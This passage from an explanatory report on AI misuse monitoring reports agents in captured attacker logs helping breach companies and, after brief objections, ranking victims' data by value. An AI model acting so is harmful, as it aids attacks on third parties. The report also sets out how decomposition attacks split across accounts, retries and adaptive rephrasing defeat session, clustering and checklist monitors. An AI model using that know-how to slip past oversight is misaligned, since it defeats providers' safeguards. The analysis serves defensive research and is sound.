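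Isak and Dressman compared Magnet with two other monitors on 336 scenarios. One judged each session alone, and the other reduced the history to the 20 messages most similar to descriptions of the listed attacks. All three used the same language model and the same list of components. The F1 score in the results is 2PR/(P + R), which is high only if precision P and recall R are both high.

| Monitor | Recall | Precision | F1 |
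|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Each session alone | 44.6% | 96.2% | 61.0% |
| Compressed history | 72.0% | 94.5% | 81.8% |
| Magnet | 75.0% | about 95% | 84.0% |

Magnet's precision here is calculated from its recall and F1. The test set was balanced, and the percentages fit a split of 168 malicious and 168 harmless scenarios. If that is right, Magnet caught 126 attacks, compression caught 121, and judging each session separately caught 75. Looking across sessions caught far more attacks, but a difference of five is weak evidence that a checklist is better than compression.

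The high precision depends on the balanced test set. With the same split, Magnet wrongly flagged 6 of 168 harmless scenarios, so its precision would fall to about 2% if one account in 1,000 were malicious.

In Isak and Dressman's test, adding harmless sessions made little difference to any of the three monitors, although they argue that compression loses the signal when most of a user's sessions are harmless. Heavy repetition in a user's history had a larger effect, cutting compression's recall from 59% to 43% and Magnet's from 73% to 66% on a sample of 100 attacks. In theory, repetition cannot change Magnet's record, so the drop in its recall presumably came from the language model that fills in the checklist.

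That model's mistakes could become a bigger problem over a long period because the record never shrinks. Suppose it wrongly marks each of the four components in one harmless session out of 1,000, independently of the others. After 100 sessions, about 0.3% of honest users would have at least three components falsely marked and be flagged. After 1,000 sessions, about 53% would. Real errors would not be so independent, but a company running such a monitor for years would need to let old marks expire or set a higher threshold for heavy users.

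### What the experts have to know in advance

Magnet can recognise only attacks that somebody has already broken down into components. Isak and Dressman compare it to signature-based detection, the traditional antivirus method of looking for known patterns, which is precise on familiar threats but misses new ones. Both types of attack in their test were on the experts' list, so the 75% recall does not show how the monitor would do on an attack nobody had anticipated. Brown and colleagues' buffer needs no such list. A capable judge might notice an unfamiliar pattern in it, but would have to do so without being told what to look for.

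The list also has to be at the right level of detail. If a component is as broad as "working code", nearly every programmer will have it. If it is very narrow, the monitor will miss a user who reaches the same goal with a slightly different tool. Isak and Dressman gave every component equal weight, but some are much harder to find elsewhere than others. A user who already has two of the four components from a textbook may never reach the 75% threshold, even if the AI supplies the only difficult one.

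All these monitors need an identifier that stays the same across sessions, so someone can split the evidence by using several accounts. Isak and Dressman also left out products that give the model a memory of past conversations. A monitor could check that memory too, but tampering with it would affect later sessions.

### Tracking capability or intent

By design, Magnet does not analyse the user's requests. Isak and Dressman argue against tracking intent because users can describe a harmful purpose in innocent terms. The output is harder to disguise, since a component has to work to be useful to the attacker.

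Azarafrooz argues nearly the opposite: the prompt is the best place to look because it is closest to what the user wants. The user's goal shapes the prompt, the prompt shapes the agent's actions, and the actions shape the logs. If each stage depends on the goal only through the stage before it, a result from information theory, the data-processing inequality, gives

I(goal; prompt) ≥ I(goal; actions) ≥ I(goal; logs),

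where I is mutual information, a measure of how much knowing one thing reduces uncertainty about another. Later stages can lose information about the goal but can't add any.

The inequality is correct but supports a weaker conclusion than Azarafrooz suggests. It limits what a perfect reader could learn, but a real monitor may recognise a finished component more easily than it can guess the purpose of a request. A carefully worded prompt may also reveal almost nothing about the user's goal. Most importantly, the inequality concerns what the user wants, while Magnet tracks what the user has obtained. A refused request may reveal a great deal about the user's goal without giving the user anything.

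This difference affects how researchers score the monitors. The Magnet test seems to have included failed attacks among its harmless scenarios. This is reasonable for measuring capability, but it favours a monitor that reads only outputs. A provider looking for malicious users would count at least some of those attacks as misses if the monitor did not flag them.

The strongest objection to tracking capability is that honest users gather the same components. Suppose the four components of the job fraud are a cover letter, interview answers, working code and messages to colleagues. An honest applicant who gets the job and uses AI throughout will have the record 1111, the same as a fraudster's.

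Tracking the capability an account accumulates is therefore most useful when honest people rarely need the whole combination of components. Suppose one account in 10,000 is malicious and 80% of malicious accounts reach the threshold for a flag. If one honest account in 10,000 also reaches it, only 44% of flags will be correct. For a set of common programming tasks, more honest accounts than that would probably reach it. Experts can estimate which components an attack requires, but they also need data on how often ordinary customers collect them.

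Isak and Dressman would keep intent as a separate signal rather than ignore it, so that an organisation can set its own threshold for each signal. That seems right, because the two call for different responses. A user with three components and no sign of a harmful purpose might reasonably face a question or an identity check before getting the fourth. A user who has stated a harmful purpose but obtained nothing may still need watching. If the monitor averaged the two signals, both users could get the same middling score.

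### How long providers keep the records

A monitor cannot compare this week's session with last month's unless someone has kept a record of last month's. Many businesses have wanted zero data retention, an agreement under which the provider does not store their prompts or the model's answers. This protects confidential material such as medical records and legal advice, but it also limits monitoring. OpenAI's *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026) explains that the company's existing safety systems for these customers judge each interaction separately.

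Anthropic stopped offering zero retention by default on its most capable models in June 2026. *Data retention practices for Covered Models* explains that some misuse, such as espionage and data extortion campaigns, becomes visible only when classifiers can compare many requests. The policy applies to versions 5, 5.1 and 5.2 of Fable and Mythos, according to Anthropic's *Covered Models* page. Anthropic keeps prompts and answers for at least 30 days and then deletes them, unless they are part of a safety investigation or the law requires otherwise. Automated systems check the stored data. A small group of approved staff can read it only in limited circumstances, such as after a flag, and Anthropic logs each access.

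Anthropic expected customers to dislike its data-logging requirement. Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs* (2026) quotes a risk report in which the company calls the policy essential for detecting attacks that span multiple requests, but acknowledges "real risks to our business success".

Both companies have since developed systems that compare sessions without giving their own staff the text. Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* describes a system that lets business customers store the data in their own cloud accounts, under their own encryption keys. Anthropic's automated systems analyse a rolling window of traffic and send any flags to the customer. Bonifacic (2026), in *Anthropic softens its data retention policy for Mythos and Fable model use*, reported on November 23 that enterprise customers could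 now keep prompts and responses on their own servers. During the rollout, Anthropic lets some eligible customers use Fable with zero retention for internal business applications, though its real-time classifiers still check these customers' traffic.

OpenAI's equivalent, Private Safety Processing, also looks for patterns across related interactions. If it finds one, the customer gets a full alert, while OpenAI learns only the category and severity. The main arrangements now are:

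| Arrangement | Where prompts and answers are stored | Can automated systems compare sessions? |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, default for Fable and Mythos | With Anthropic or the cloud platform, for at least 30 days | Yes |
| Anthropic, Enterprise Frontier Safeguards | Can be in the customer's own cloud account | Yes, within a rolling window |
| Anthropic, temporary zero retention for Fable | Not stored | Not from stored text |
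| OpenAI, default for the API | With OpenAI, normally for up to 30 days | Yes |
| OpenAI, zero retention alone | Not stored in monitoring logs | No |
| OpenAI, zero retention with Private Safety Processing | In storage the customer controls | Yes |

These terms apply to businesses and developers. OpenAI's zero-retention controls do not cover personal ChatGPT plans, and Anthropic was already retaining conversations from its consumer plans before June.

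Zero retention also has exceptions. In its API documentation, OpenAI reserves the right to withdraw it from specific customers for particular models, with advance written notice. OpenAI may then keep their content in encrypted logs that staff do not review unless the law requires it. To investigate or prevent severe risks, it may instead store flagged content and have people read it. OpenAI also keeps images that its classifier flags as possible child sexual abuse material, whatever the customer's settings.

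A 30-day record is long enough for many attacks, but some harmful projects take months. Suppose the five sessions in the Magnet example fell on days 1, 5, 10, 12 and 50. On day 50, a monitor that could see only the past 30 days would have just the last session, 0010. Job fraud can easily be this slow, because employers take weeks to hire people. Help Net Security's *Anthropic's Enterprise Frontier Safeguards lets your Claude logs stay in your cloud* (2026) notes that Anthropic had argued for storing data for a "meaningful period" without showing that 30 days was the right length. The company also had not disclosed the length of the new system's rolling window.

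A provider could keep a Magnet-style checklist after deleting the conversations behind it. The four digits take up almost no space and reveal far less than the full text. But deleting the conversations has a serious drawback for a monitor with low precision. A reviewer who saw 1110 six months later could not check whether the model had filled in the checklist correctly, and the user would have no good way to contest it.

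Moving the data to the customer also means that the customer has to staff the alert queue, as Help Net Security points out. This works well when a criminal has stolen an employee's login details, since the employer wants to stop the thief and knows what the employee normally does. It is less reassuring if the people running the company are misusing the model, because the alerts may go to them. OpenAI's design addresses this more directly, since OpenAI can use an alert's category and severity to decide whether to act against the customer.

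Even a provider that retains data may have an incomplete history of a user. Anthropic's *Turn on data retention for a Workspace* guide explains how a zero-retention customer can switch on 30-day storage for a single workspace, a separate area within the customer's account, while leaving its other workspaces on zero retention. If an employee asks for one component in a workspace that stores data and another in one that doesn't, the monitor can compare only the first request with that employee's later ones.

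## Linking activity across accounts, and when it cannot be done

A separate record for each account is of little use when one fraudster runs an account for every invented job applicant, because each account looks like one person applying for jobs. The provider has to link the accounts to find the operation. Similar requests may connect them, or something else may, such as a shared payment card.

### Grouping conversations by topic

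*Clio* (Tamkin, McCain and colleagues, 2024) describes an early system from Anthropic for comparing conversations across accounts. A language model first summarises each conversation, for example by the task the user wanted done. Software turns each summary into an embedding, a list of numbers calculated so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists, and groups similar embeddings into clusters. The model then titles each cluster and arranges the clusters in a hierarchy that an analyst can browse. On nearly 20,000 synthetic conversations, Clio recovered the right categories 94% of the time, compared with 5% for guessing. Processing 100,000 conversations cost about $49.

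Clio helped Anthropic find abuse that no single conversation revealed. One large cluster contained requests to Claude from many accounts for search-engine keywords on the same topic. None of the conversations broke Anthropic's rules, but staff investigated the accounts, found a coordinated operation and removed it. Clio also exposed mistakes in the company's classifiers, which often flagged people who wanted help with a résumé or job application, possibly because those documents contain many personal details.

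Clio works on batches of stored conversations, so it finds an operation after the fact. Tamkin and colleagues acknowledge that it can't determine a user's intent, and that it would miss a single case of extreme misuse because it looks for patterns across many conversations. Anthropic did not ban anyone based on a suspicious cluster alone; authorised staff first reviewed the conversations in it.

This kind of search reduces users' privacy. When Anthropic uses Clio to study ordinary use, it discards clusters that come from only a few accounts, and a model removes any cluster whose summary contains private details. *CLIOPATRA* (2026) and *CanaryBench* (2026) examine how private information can leak through such summaries. In safety investigations, Anthropic turns off these two protections and lets a small number of staff trace the results to individual accounts, because they can't act on a summary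 that doesn't identify who was involved.

### Clustering in real time

Sorting every stored conversation again whenever a new request arrives would be far too slow to stop an attack in progress. The cross-account monitor that Brown and colleagues built compares each request with a running set of clusters instead:

1. An ordinary monitor reads the current session and gives the request a suspicion score between 0 and 1.
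2. The system computes an embedding e of the session and finds the cluster j whose centre c_j is most similar, which is the one with the largest product e·c_j. If even that similarity is below a threshold, the request starts a new cluster. Otherwise it joins the existing one and shifts its centre slightly.
3. The system adds the session to the cluster's list of evidence, removes duplicates and ranks the list by suspicion score.
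4. If the request is suspicious but not bad enough to refuse outright, or if the cluster has built up enough evidence, a language model reads the most suspicious sessions together and decides whether to refuse the request.

A cluster has enough evidence when its k highest scores add up to more than a set total and each exceeds a minimum. Suppose k is 4, the total is 2, the minimum is 0.4, and the ordinary monitor refuses a single request only if it scores at least 0.9. If four accounts each send a similar request that scores 0.6, the ordinary monitor allows all four. Their scores add up to 2.4, so the second model reviews them together. It is instructed to treat suspicious steps in several sessions as stronger evidence than repetition within one session.

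With a million stored sessions in 1,000 clusters, the system makes 1,000 comparisons per request instead of a million. It also rarely calls the second model, so about 99% of requests took little longer than with an ordinary monitor.

Brown and colleagues tested the system on hacking exercises that an AI agent had split across separate accounts. They hid the exercises among harmless traffic recorded from coding and web-browsing agents.

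| Harmless conversations per harmful one | Monitor | Campaigns caught | Harmless conversations interrupted |
|---:|---|---:|---:|
| 10 | Single-session | 75.0% | 2.72% |
| 10 | Cross-account | 81.1–87.2% | 2.35–3.09% |
| 100 | Single-session | 55% | 1.47% |
| 100 | Cross-account | 65.8% | 1.47% |
| 100 | Single-session, more sensitive setting | 85.0% | 9.01% |
| 100 | Cross-account, more sensitive setting | 85.0% | 4.30% |

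The last two rows show the benefit most clearly. In a stream of 27,200 harmless conversations and 272 harmful ones, the cross-account monitor would interrupt about 1,170 harmless conversations to catch 85% of campaigns, while the single-session monitor would interrupt about 2,450 to catch the same share. The cross-account monitor also caught attacks about 30% earlier, counted in harmful steps.

Even so, 1,170 false interruptions is more than four for every harmful conversation. A large provider's traffic surely contains far more than 100 harmless conversations for each harmful one, and Brown and colleagues report that the monitor's advantage narrows as harmless traffic grows very large.

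### What two months of attacks improved

Six people then spent two months attacking successive versions of the monitor while able to see all its scores and clusters. They made more than 100,000 attempts under 1,159 user IDs, an average of nearly 200 IDs per person.

Their work led to two changes. Pieces of one attack had sometimes landed in neighbouring clusters, none of which held enough evidence to be reviewed promptly, so the monitor now checks each request against a group of related clusters. Ambiguous old sessions had also stayed in the clusters for too long and caused false alarms. The monitor now removes duplicates and shows the second model only the most suspicious evidence.

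The monitor also helped to catch ordinary jailbreaks during the exercise, an unplanned benefit that arose because people who find a promising technique try variants of it from several accounts. It flagged harmful requests more often as related activity built up in other sessions, but a longer history within one conversation soon stopped making a difference. Six people working on the same exercises probably resemble one another more than unrelated criminals would, so the benefit may be smaller in practice. Brown and colleagues also acknowledge that a determined attacker can still hide enough evidence to complete part of a task.

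### Pieces with a common purpose but different topics

Clustering by topic would put a cover letter and a question about a database far apart, even if both serve the same job fraud, because the texts have little in common. Sun, Li and colleagues (2026) tried to solve this in *TwinGate* by changing how the software computes embeddings.

TwinGate uses no account data. It relies on two encoders, which are programs that turn text into embeddings. The first was trained on thousands of harmful goals that other models had split into pieces, and it learned to place pieces of the same goal close together even when their topics differed. This risks grouping honest people with attackers because they ask about related subjects, so TwinGate checks the result against a second encoder that had no such training. On goals it had not seen in training, TwinGate recognised more than 76% of the malicious ones,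 with a false-positive rate below 0.2%.

That is a far lower false-positive rate than Brown and colleagues' monitor had, though on different data. Most of the harmless requests came from general collections of instructions and chats, and few of those users would have wanted the same pieces as an attacker. The test is therefore weak evidence of the false-positive rate when many honest people want those pieces.

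### What the provider cannot see

Bowen Sun, who led the TwinGate work, took up that problem a few months later with a largely different team. Sun, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Decomposition Attacks Across Unlinkable Identities*, start from the fact that a provider sees requests and accounts but not who combines the answers elsewhere. They define four terms:

- A *linkable group* is a set of requests that the provider can connect, whether by account, timing, network route or other metadata.
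- An *access coalition* is whoever can put a set of answers together. It may be one person behind many linkable groups.
- An *operation* is one piece of functionality that a harmful task requires.
- A *matched control* is an honest user's request for the same operation, whose answer never joins the other pieces.

Suppose three accounts each ask for one of the operations A, B and C, which together complete a harmful task. The accounts might all belong to one attacker, or to three strangers with innocent reasons for asking. If the provider sees the same requests, accounts and timing in both cases, any monitor must treat both cases the same way. Allowing all three requests lets the attacker succeed, and blocking one may turn away an innocent stranger. The earlier argument about two people who send identical text therefore also applies to the provider's entire traffic.

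Analysing the requests more thoroughly can't solve this problem. Embeddings, draft answers and the model's internal activations are all computed from the same requests, so by the data-processing inequality they add no information about who combines the answers. They can still help identify which operation a request is for, and an output filter can remove dangerous content from an answer.

### The cost of stopping every attack

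Sun and colleagues then calculated how well an ideal monitor could do. This monitor always knows which operation a request is for and which requests are linkable. The attacker gets one attempt at each operation, and nothing the monitor can see distinguishes the attacker's request from the matched controls. Under these conditions, the lowest possible attack success rate is

max(0, 1 − B/D),

where B is the number of matched controls that the monitor may block on average, and D is the number it would have to block to stop every task.

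A task fails if any one of its operations is missing, so the monitor should block the operation that the fewest honest users request. If a task needs three operations, and 5, 12 and 40 honest users request them, the task adds 5 to D. The monitor can't distinguish the attacker's request from the five honest ones, so it has to block all six. If doing this for every task would block too many honest requests, the best strategy is to toss a weighted coin once for the whole campaign and, depending on the result, block the chosen operation in every task or block nothing.

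The researchers' benchmark has 91 harmful programming tasks that require 365 operations in total. If each operation has exactly one matched control, every task adds 1 to D, so D is 91. To stop every task, the provider must then block 91 of the 365 harmless controls, or 24.9%. If the provider will block only 1% of them, B is 3.65 and attacks still succeed about 96% of the time (1 − 3.65/91).

The full benchmark has 11,393 matched controls, with between 10 and 53 for each operation. The monitor can choose to block the operations with fewer controls. D is 1,998, so stopping every task also blocks 17.5% of the matched controls. If the monitor can block at most 1% of them, the formula still gives an attack success rate of about 94%.

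These percentages cover only the honest users who want the same operations as an attacker, and such users may be a tiny share of the total. In one simulation by Sun and colleagues, they sent 0.061% of all harmless requests, so a monitor that blocked a quarter of those would turn away only about 0.0155% of harmless requests overall. Sun and colleagues warn that the overall figure understates the burden on honest users, because the refusals fall on a small group who may depend on that kind of help.

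Both figures matter to a provider. It would struggle to justify refusing a quarter of the people who need a common programming function just to catch a few fraudsters. If the request is for a step towards a biological weapon, the harm could be large enough to justify refusing everyone who makes it, by the same calculation as in the earlier pathogen example.

### When account history helps

The monitor can block fewer honest users if they and the attackers use accounts differently. For example, if the honest users who want an operation return under established accounts and the attack comes from new ones, the monitor can allow the established accounts and block the new ones. In the most favourable arrangement that Sun and colleagues tested, this stopped every attack and blocked only about 0.8% of the matched controls. If every honest user also appears under a new account, the share of controls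 blocked is again 17.5%.

The researchers also tried 800 random arrangements between these extremes. When at most 1% of matched controls could be blocked, the median attack success rate was 80%, and nine out of ten arrangements had rates between 36% and 91%. Account history can therefore greatly affect how often attacks succeed, but public data don't show which arrangement is closest to real traffic.

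### How retries worsen the trade-off

The calculation so far gives the attacker one attempt at each operation. If everyone can try up to R times, the lowest attack success rate becomes

max(0, 1 − β / (d·[R − (R − 1)β])),

where β is the share of harmless requests that the monitor blocks, including retries, and d is the share it would have to block to stop every attack if nobody retried. In the favourable arrangement above, d is about 0.8%. If β is 1%, the formula gives:

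| Attempts allowed | Lowest attack success rate |
|---:|---:|
| 1 | 0% |
| 2 | 37% |
| 4 | 69% |
| 8 | 84% |
| 16 | 92% |

To stop an attacker who makes 16 attempts, the monitor has to refuse all 16. It can't tell the attacker from an honest user who keeps asking, so it refuses the honest user 16 times too, and every refusal counts towards the 1% limit.

Part of this decline comes from counting blocked requests rather than blocked tasks. An honest user who never gets an answer has lost one answer, however many times they asked for it. When Sun and colleagues counted the share of users' tasks that the monitor blocked completely, the limit no longer depended on the number of attempts.

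Retries do more damage when a monitor sometimes allows an operation and sometimes blocks it. If each attempt passes with probability r, independently of the others, an attacker who needs n operations succeeds with probability

[1 − (1 − r)^R]^n.

With r = 0.5 and n = 4, this is about 6% for one attempt at each operation and 88% for five. In the researchers' simulations, attackers who learned from refusals had a median success rate of 99.4%, compared with 47.2% for those who did not adapt. The provider can't learn in the same way, because it can't tell from a refusal whether the person it blocked was honest.

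A provider can prevent this by refusing at least one essential operation every time, whoever asks and however they phrase it. That again blocks every honest user who needs that operation.

### A test of ten policies

These are limits for an ideal monitor, so Sun and colleagues also tested monitors that someone could build. Two DeepSeek screening models refused every task in the benchmark when asked for it outright, but a DeepSeek model would supply each piece. The researchers set each monitor's thresholds on a separate group of tasks, aiming to block no more than 1% of matched controls and 0.5% of ordinary requests. They then applied the same thresholds to the main test tasks and to a further set that differed more from the development tasks.

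The table gives results for one attempt at each operation. "Blocked" means the share of matched controls blocked.

| Policy | Attack success, main tasks | Blocked | Attack success, new tasks | Blocked |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| No monitor | 100% | 0% | 100% | 0% |
| Word-pattern classifier | 94.6% | 1.3% | 100% | 0% |
| Ready-made safety classifier | 100% | 0% | 99.0% | 0.3% |
| TwinGate | 100% | 0% | 100% | 0% |
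| Cross-account clustering | 100% | 0% | 100% | 0% |
| Running summary of related requests | 97.6% | 0.6% | 2.5% | 64.7% |
| Comparison with descriptions of harmful tasks | 94.4% | 1.4% | 48.6% | 19.0% |
| Record of neutral request summaries | 100% | 0% | 100% | 0% |
| Matching to a list of known operations | 93.9% | 1.4% | 83.5% | 4.6% |
| Perfect recognition, one record for all users | 0% | 22.3% | 0% | 25.5% |

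Every policy either let nearly all the attacks through or blocked too many honest users. On the main tasks, the running summary, adapted from Chen and colleagues' sequential monitor, did best within the limits, stopping about 2% of attacks. On the new tasks, it stopped almost all attacks, but only by refusing about two-thirds of the honest users who wanted the same operations.

Five of the eight scoring methods distinguished requests involving the benchmark's operations from ordinary chat, with an AUC of about 0.97 to 0.99. But across 1,381 threshold settings on the new tasks, the monitors blocked attack requests a median of only 1.03 times as often as matched controls, so they could rarely tell which requests' answers would later be combined.

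The policy with perfect recognition shows the same problem. It kept one record for all users and blocked whichever request would complete a harmful task, even if other users had received the earlier pieces. When the researchers gave each linkable group its own record, the policy blocked no honest users, but attackers who spread their requests over separate accounts succeeded every time.

The researchers also ran a version that was easier for the monitors, to check that the benchmark could detect a successful defence. Matching requests to known operations stopped every attack at the first attempt, but about 99% succeeded when the attackers could try once more.

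The results for individual monitors deserve less weight than the general pattern. Every policy that used a language model as a judge used the same small model, which read at most 400 characters of each request. Every matched control began with a long passage of background, so the judges almost never reached the actual request. TwinGate's encoders read only 3.5% to 4.9% of a typical request. After the researchers repaired TwinGate's input, its AUC for recognising the operations rose to 0.78, but its AUC for telling attack requests from matched controls was 0.496, no better than guessing. The test of cross-account clustering is therefore a poor guide to how well Brown and colleagues' original system would have done.

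The benchmark also builds in the theory's assumption that attackers and honest users look alike. For each operation, the researchers took a set of equivalent requests and assigned one to the attacker, rotating the choice so that no feature of a request could reveal whether it was the attacker's. This is the right way to test what follows from the assumption, but it can't show how often the assumption holds.

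### Why clustering works in one test and fails in another

Brown and colleagues hid hacking exercises among ordinary coding and web-browsing tasks. Pieces of the same exercise tended to resemble one another and to differ from most of the harmless traffic, so suspicious requests fell into the same clusters. Sun and colleagues surrounded each piece of an attack with honest requests for the same thing, so a cluster of similar requests could come from one attacker or from many unrelated users. Both results can be correct because the harmless traffic was different, and a provider could face both situations.

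Clustering should therefore work best against attackers who ask for unusual things, repeat themselves or return to accounts the provider already suspects. The job fraud has few of these features. Its cover letters would cluster with those of a vast number of honest applicants. The operation with 22 personas sent up to 60 applications a day, which would look odd from one account but comes to fewer than three a day per persona.

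Information other than the text may still connect the personas. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) describes how the company attributed about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to three AI companies that were copying Claude's abilities. The evidence included network addresses, request metadata, shared payment methods, coordinated timing and reports from other companies that had seen the same actors. In Sun and colleagues' terms, each connection merges several linkable groups into one, and the proof applies only to the groups that remain separate.

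Those campaigns generated more than 16 million exchanges, many of them repetitive, which gave investigators plenty to compare. A person who needs 30 answers over six months leaves much less evidence.

### Identity checks and the cost of a new account

If better analysis of the requests can't reveal who combines the answers, a provider needs other evidence or a way to limit what new accounts can do. An identity check can provide some of that evidence if the provider also checks whether the same person has already verified another account.

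Forrester's *Anthropic’s Claude Rolls Out End-User Identity Verification* reports that Anthropic requires some users to verify a government ID for "a few use cases", which it has not specified. OpenAI's *API Organization Verification* page says the company may require proof of identity, business details or both before a customer can use certain products or models. These checks apply to many more people than the schemes that give vetted specialists extra access.

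Limiting how often someone can use the same ID makes it harder to obtain many accounts. Gülen (2025), in *OpenAI wants your ID before you access its future APIs*, reported that OpenAI would let one ID verify only one organisation every 90 days. At that rate, verifying 22 organisations with a single ID would take more than five years. The rule is much weaker against people with a supply of stolen or borrowed IDs, which the job fraudsters may well have.

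Identity checks also shut out some honest people. Anthropic does not accept digital driving licences or temporary paper IDs, and OpenAI's 2025 rules required an ID from a supported country. Users must trust more companies with sensitive information. Persona, which runs checks for Anthropic, collects and holds the ID and selfie, while Anthropic decides how long to keep them. Someone who asks a chatbot about an illness or a legal problem may reasonably not want their passport linked to the account.

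Sun and colleagues mention privacy-protecting credentials as another possibility. In principle, such a credential could prove that a person has only one account without telling the provider who they are. People would still have to prove their identity to the organisation that issues it, and anyone that organisation turned away would lose access.

A provider could instead make new accounts expensive. In Sun and colleagues' simulations on the new tasks, an attack used between 3.5 and 5.4 accounts on average, even when the attacker could make five attempts at each operation. If each account cost $100, the average attack would cost at most about $540. The fee would do little to deter someone who expects a programmer's salary, but it would be a lot of money for a student who wants to try a model. It would be a much greater obstacle to very large operations. Anthropic found one network that ran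 more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once, which would cost over $2 million at $100 each.

Limiting what new accounts can do has a similar effect without charging anyone. A provider could allow fewer requests at first, or withhold its most sensitive functions until an account has some history. This moves traffic towards the favourable case, where honest users are familiar and attackers are new, but honest newcomers have to wait for full access.

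### Controlling where the pieces come together

The proof assumes that the attacker can combine the answers where the provider can't see. For software, the provider can sometimes prevent that by running the code on its own systems and not releasing it. The provider could then see what the assembled program does, or restrict an agent's tools to systems that the user has permission to test. Sun and colleagues count trusted records of what a program did as new evidence, because nobody could derive them from the requests alone.

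This would suit an agent that already works inside a provider's sandbox, a closed environment for running programs. It would seriously restrict a programmer who needs to take the code away and use it in a product. Many companies would not want their software to run only on someone else's computers. It also does nothing about cover letters or interview answers, which are useful as soon as the applicant reads them.

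Checking each answer with an output filter before releasing it is less restrictive, though it slows down every reply. But the filter still can't detect whether the user will combine a harmless piece of information with others they obtained elsewhere.

### Sharing signals between providers

Even perfect records at one company would not include the pieces that an attacker obtained from another. Companies have begun to share some information through the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body that OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Microsoft founded in 2023. According to its *FMF Information-Sharing* page, its members signed an agreement in March 2025 covering three kinds of information: weaknesses in models, such as jailbreaks; threats, such as suspected attackers and technical signs of their activity; and dangerous capabilities.

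The Frontier Model Forum's *Progress Update* reports that members have since exchanged all three, under rules meant to protect trade secrets and comply with competition law. The Forum also plans to try sharing with companies outside its membership, starting with other developers of advanced models. The update gives no figures for how many attacks the exchange has helped to stop. In April 2026, Business Today's *OpenAI, Anthropic, Google team up to stop Chinese AI distillation threat* reported that three of the Forum's founders were using it to identify and block attempts to copy their models. Anthropic also shares technical indicators with cloud providers and the authorities.

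Sharing indicators, such as network addresses, is most useful once somebody has identified an attacker. If one company bans a fraudster and shares the network address they used, another can search for it among its own accounts. But sharing indicators doesn't let companies see each other's conversations, so two companies that had each helped with half of a malicious project that nobody had identified would probably still not notice. To find it, they would have to compare their customers' requests, including the confidential requests of millions of people who had done nothing wrong.

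The Forum's work focuses on severe risks such as biological weapons and advanced cyberattacks, so it may not cover an invented job applicant. Wider sharing would catch more ordinary fraud but also spread mistakes. If one company wrongly bans an honest applicant, that person can now open an account with another, but a shared blocklist could prevent that.

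## What monitoring has caught and missed in real misuse

Most evidence about how monitoring performs outside tests comes from AI companies' reports on accounts they have banned and from chat logs that attackers left where others could find them. The reports cover misuse that a company caught, while the logs show what the models helped with, whether or not the company noticed.

### Cases the providers caught

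The best-known case is an espionage campaign that Anthropic disclosed in November 2025. Anthropic detected suspicious activity in mid-September and concluded, after investigating, that a Chinese state-sponsored group was using Claude Code to break into technology companies, banks, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. The group tried about thirty targets and got into a few. The group had the model carry out attacks itself rather than just give advice.

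*Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats* (Guru, Moix and Klein, 2026), a later study from Anthropic, suggests why such a campaign is hard to pick out from its individual steps. It analysed 832 accounts that the company banned for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026. Automated safeguards found some of these accounts, and human investigators found others. The researchers summarised each account's activity and matched it to MITRE ATT&CK, a standard catalogue of attackers' techniques. The median account used 16 techniques. The espionage group used 30, about as many as dozens of accounts that the study rated medium-risk, and several low-risk accounts used more.

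A monitor that counted suspicious techniques would therefore not have ranked this group as exceptional. The group stood out because its agent linked the stages of an attack and chose the next step itself. Anthropic says it is developing detection signals for that kind of behaviour.

Guru and colleagues gave each account a risk score from 0 to 100 by adding scores for the threat the user posed, how much the model contributed, and the actual or possible impact. Traditional risk formulas multiply such factors, so a zero for any one of them makes the whole score zero. The researchers added them instead to avoid missing two kinds of case: an inexperienced user who means no harm but ends up with a working exploit that can spread by itself, and a user who plainly means harm and has working malware but has no known victim yet. Adding can give these two users the same total, so a reviewer would also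 need to see the three component scores.

The share of accounts rated medium-risk or higher rose from 33% in the first half of the year to 56% in the second. Anthropic takes this as a sign that attackers are using AI for more dangerous work, but acknowledges that better detection may have contributed. Finding more of the serious attackers would have raised the share even if the attackers had not changed.

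The choice of accounts also affects the results. The researchers included only accounts with enough detail to classify, so someone who made only three requests is unlikely to be among the 832. About 69% of the accounts used Claude to develop tools such as malware, and only 54 (6.5%) used it to move from one machine to another inside a victim's network. Those 54 had an average risk score of 56.4, compared with 46.8 for the whole group. Guru and colleagues conclude that most attackers use AI to prepare and that the most dangerous ones also use it during the break-in. That may well be right, but bans would produce some of the same pattern. If Anthropic closes an account while its owner is still writing malware, the owner cannot reach the later stages on that account.

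Anthropic's September 2026 report covers seven kinds of harm: cyber operations, influence operations, surveillance, fraud, biological misuse, conventional weapons, and distillation, which is copying a model's abilities by training another model on its answers. In one case, a Russian espionage group targeted more than 20 organisations, mostly in Ukraine and the rest of Europe. Anthropic could describe the group's targets, its tools and even one operator's online handle, presumably because the group used AI at every stage. As with the job fraud, a provider can see nearly all of an operation that relies on its model throughout.

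Apart from one distillation case, none of the misuse in the report involved Fable or Mythos-class models. This fits the evidence that their filters work, but it is weak evidence on its own because the report covers December 2025 to August 2026 and Fable 5 only came out in June. The report would also leave out any misuse that both the filters and the investigators missed.

### Logs the attackers left behind

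In 2026 the owner of a hacked server discovered that the intruder was using it to attack other companies, with Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex carrying out many of the tasks. The owner copied the intruder's files and gave them to security researchers. OALABS Research's *Captured Logs Reveal Hackers Using Claude and Codex to Breach Companies* describes more than 1,000 agent sessions, including prompts, tool calls and the models' reasoning. The files documented breaches of at least 14 companies. The logs recorded ten policy objections across all the sessions, nine from Claude Opus 4.5 and one from GPT-5.2-Codex.

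The objections also came late. According to Help Net Security's *Low-skilled attacker used Claude, Codex to breach 14 companies* (2026), most came when the attacker asked how to make money from stolen data. The models often correctly identified this as something an authorised security test would not include, but the attacker already had the data and eventually got a list of suggestions anyway. In one session, Claude wrote a report titled "Goldmine" that ranked the victims by the possible value of their information.

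Ten objections in 1,000 sessions do not amount to a 1% detection rate, partly because some of the sessions were not attacks. The intruder was using a copy of Claude Code that he had stolen from a software developer, and its folders still held the developer's old projects. He also once asked Claude to improve his résumé. More importantly, logs on an attacker's machine record when a model objected, but not whether a monitor at Anthropic or OpenAI silently flagged the account.

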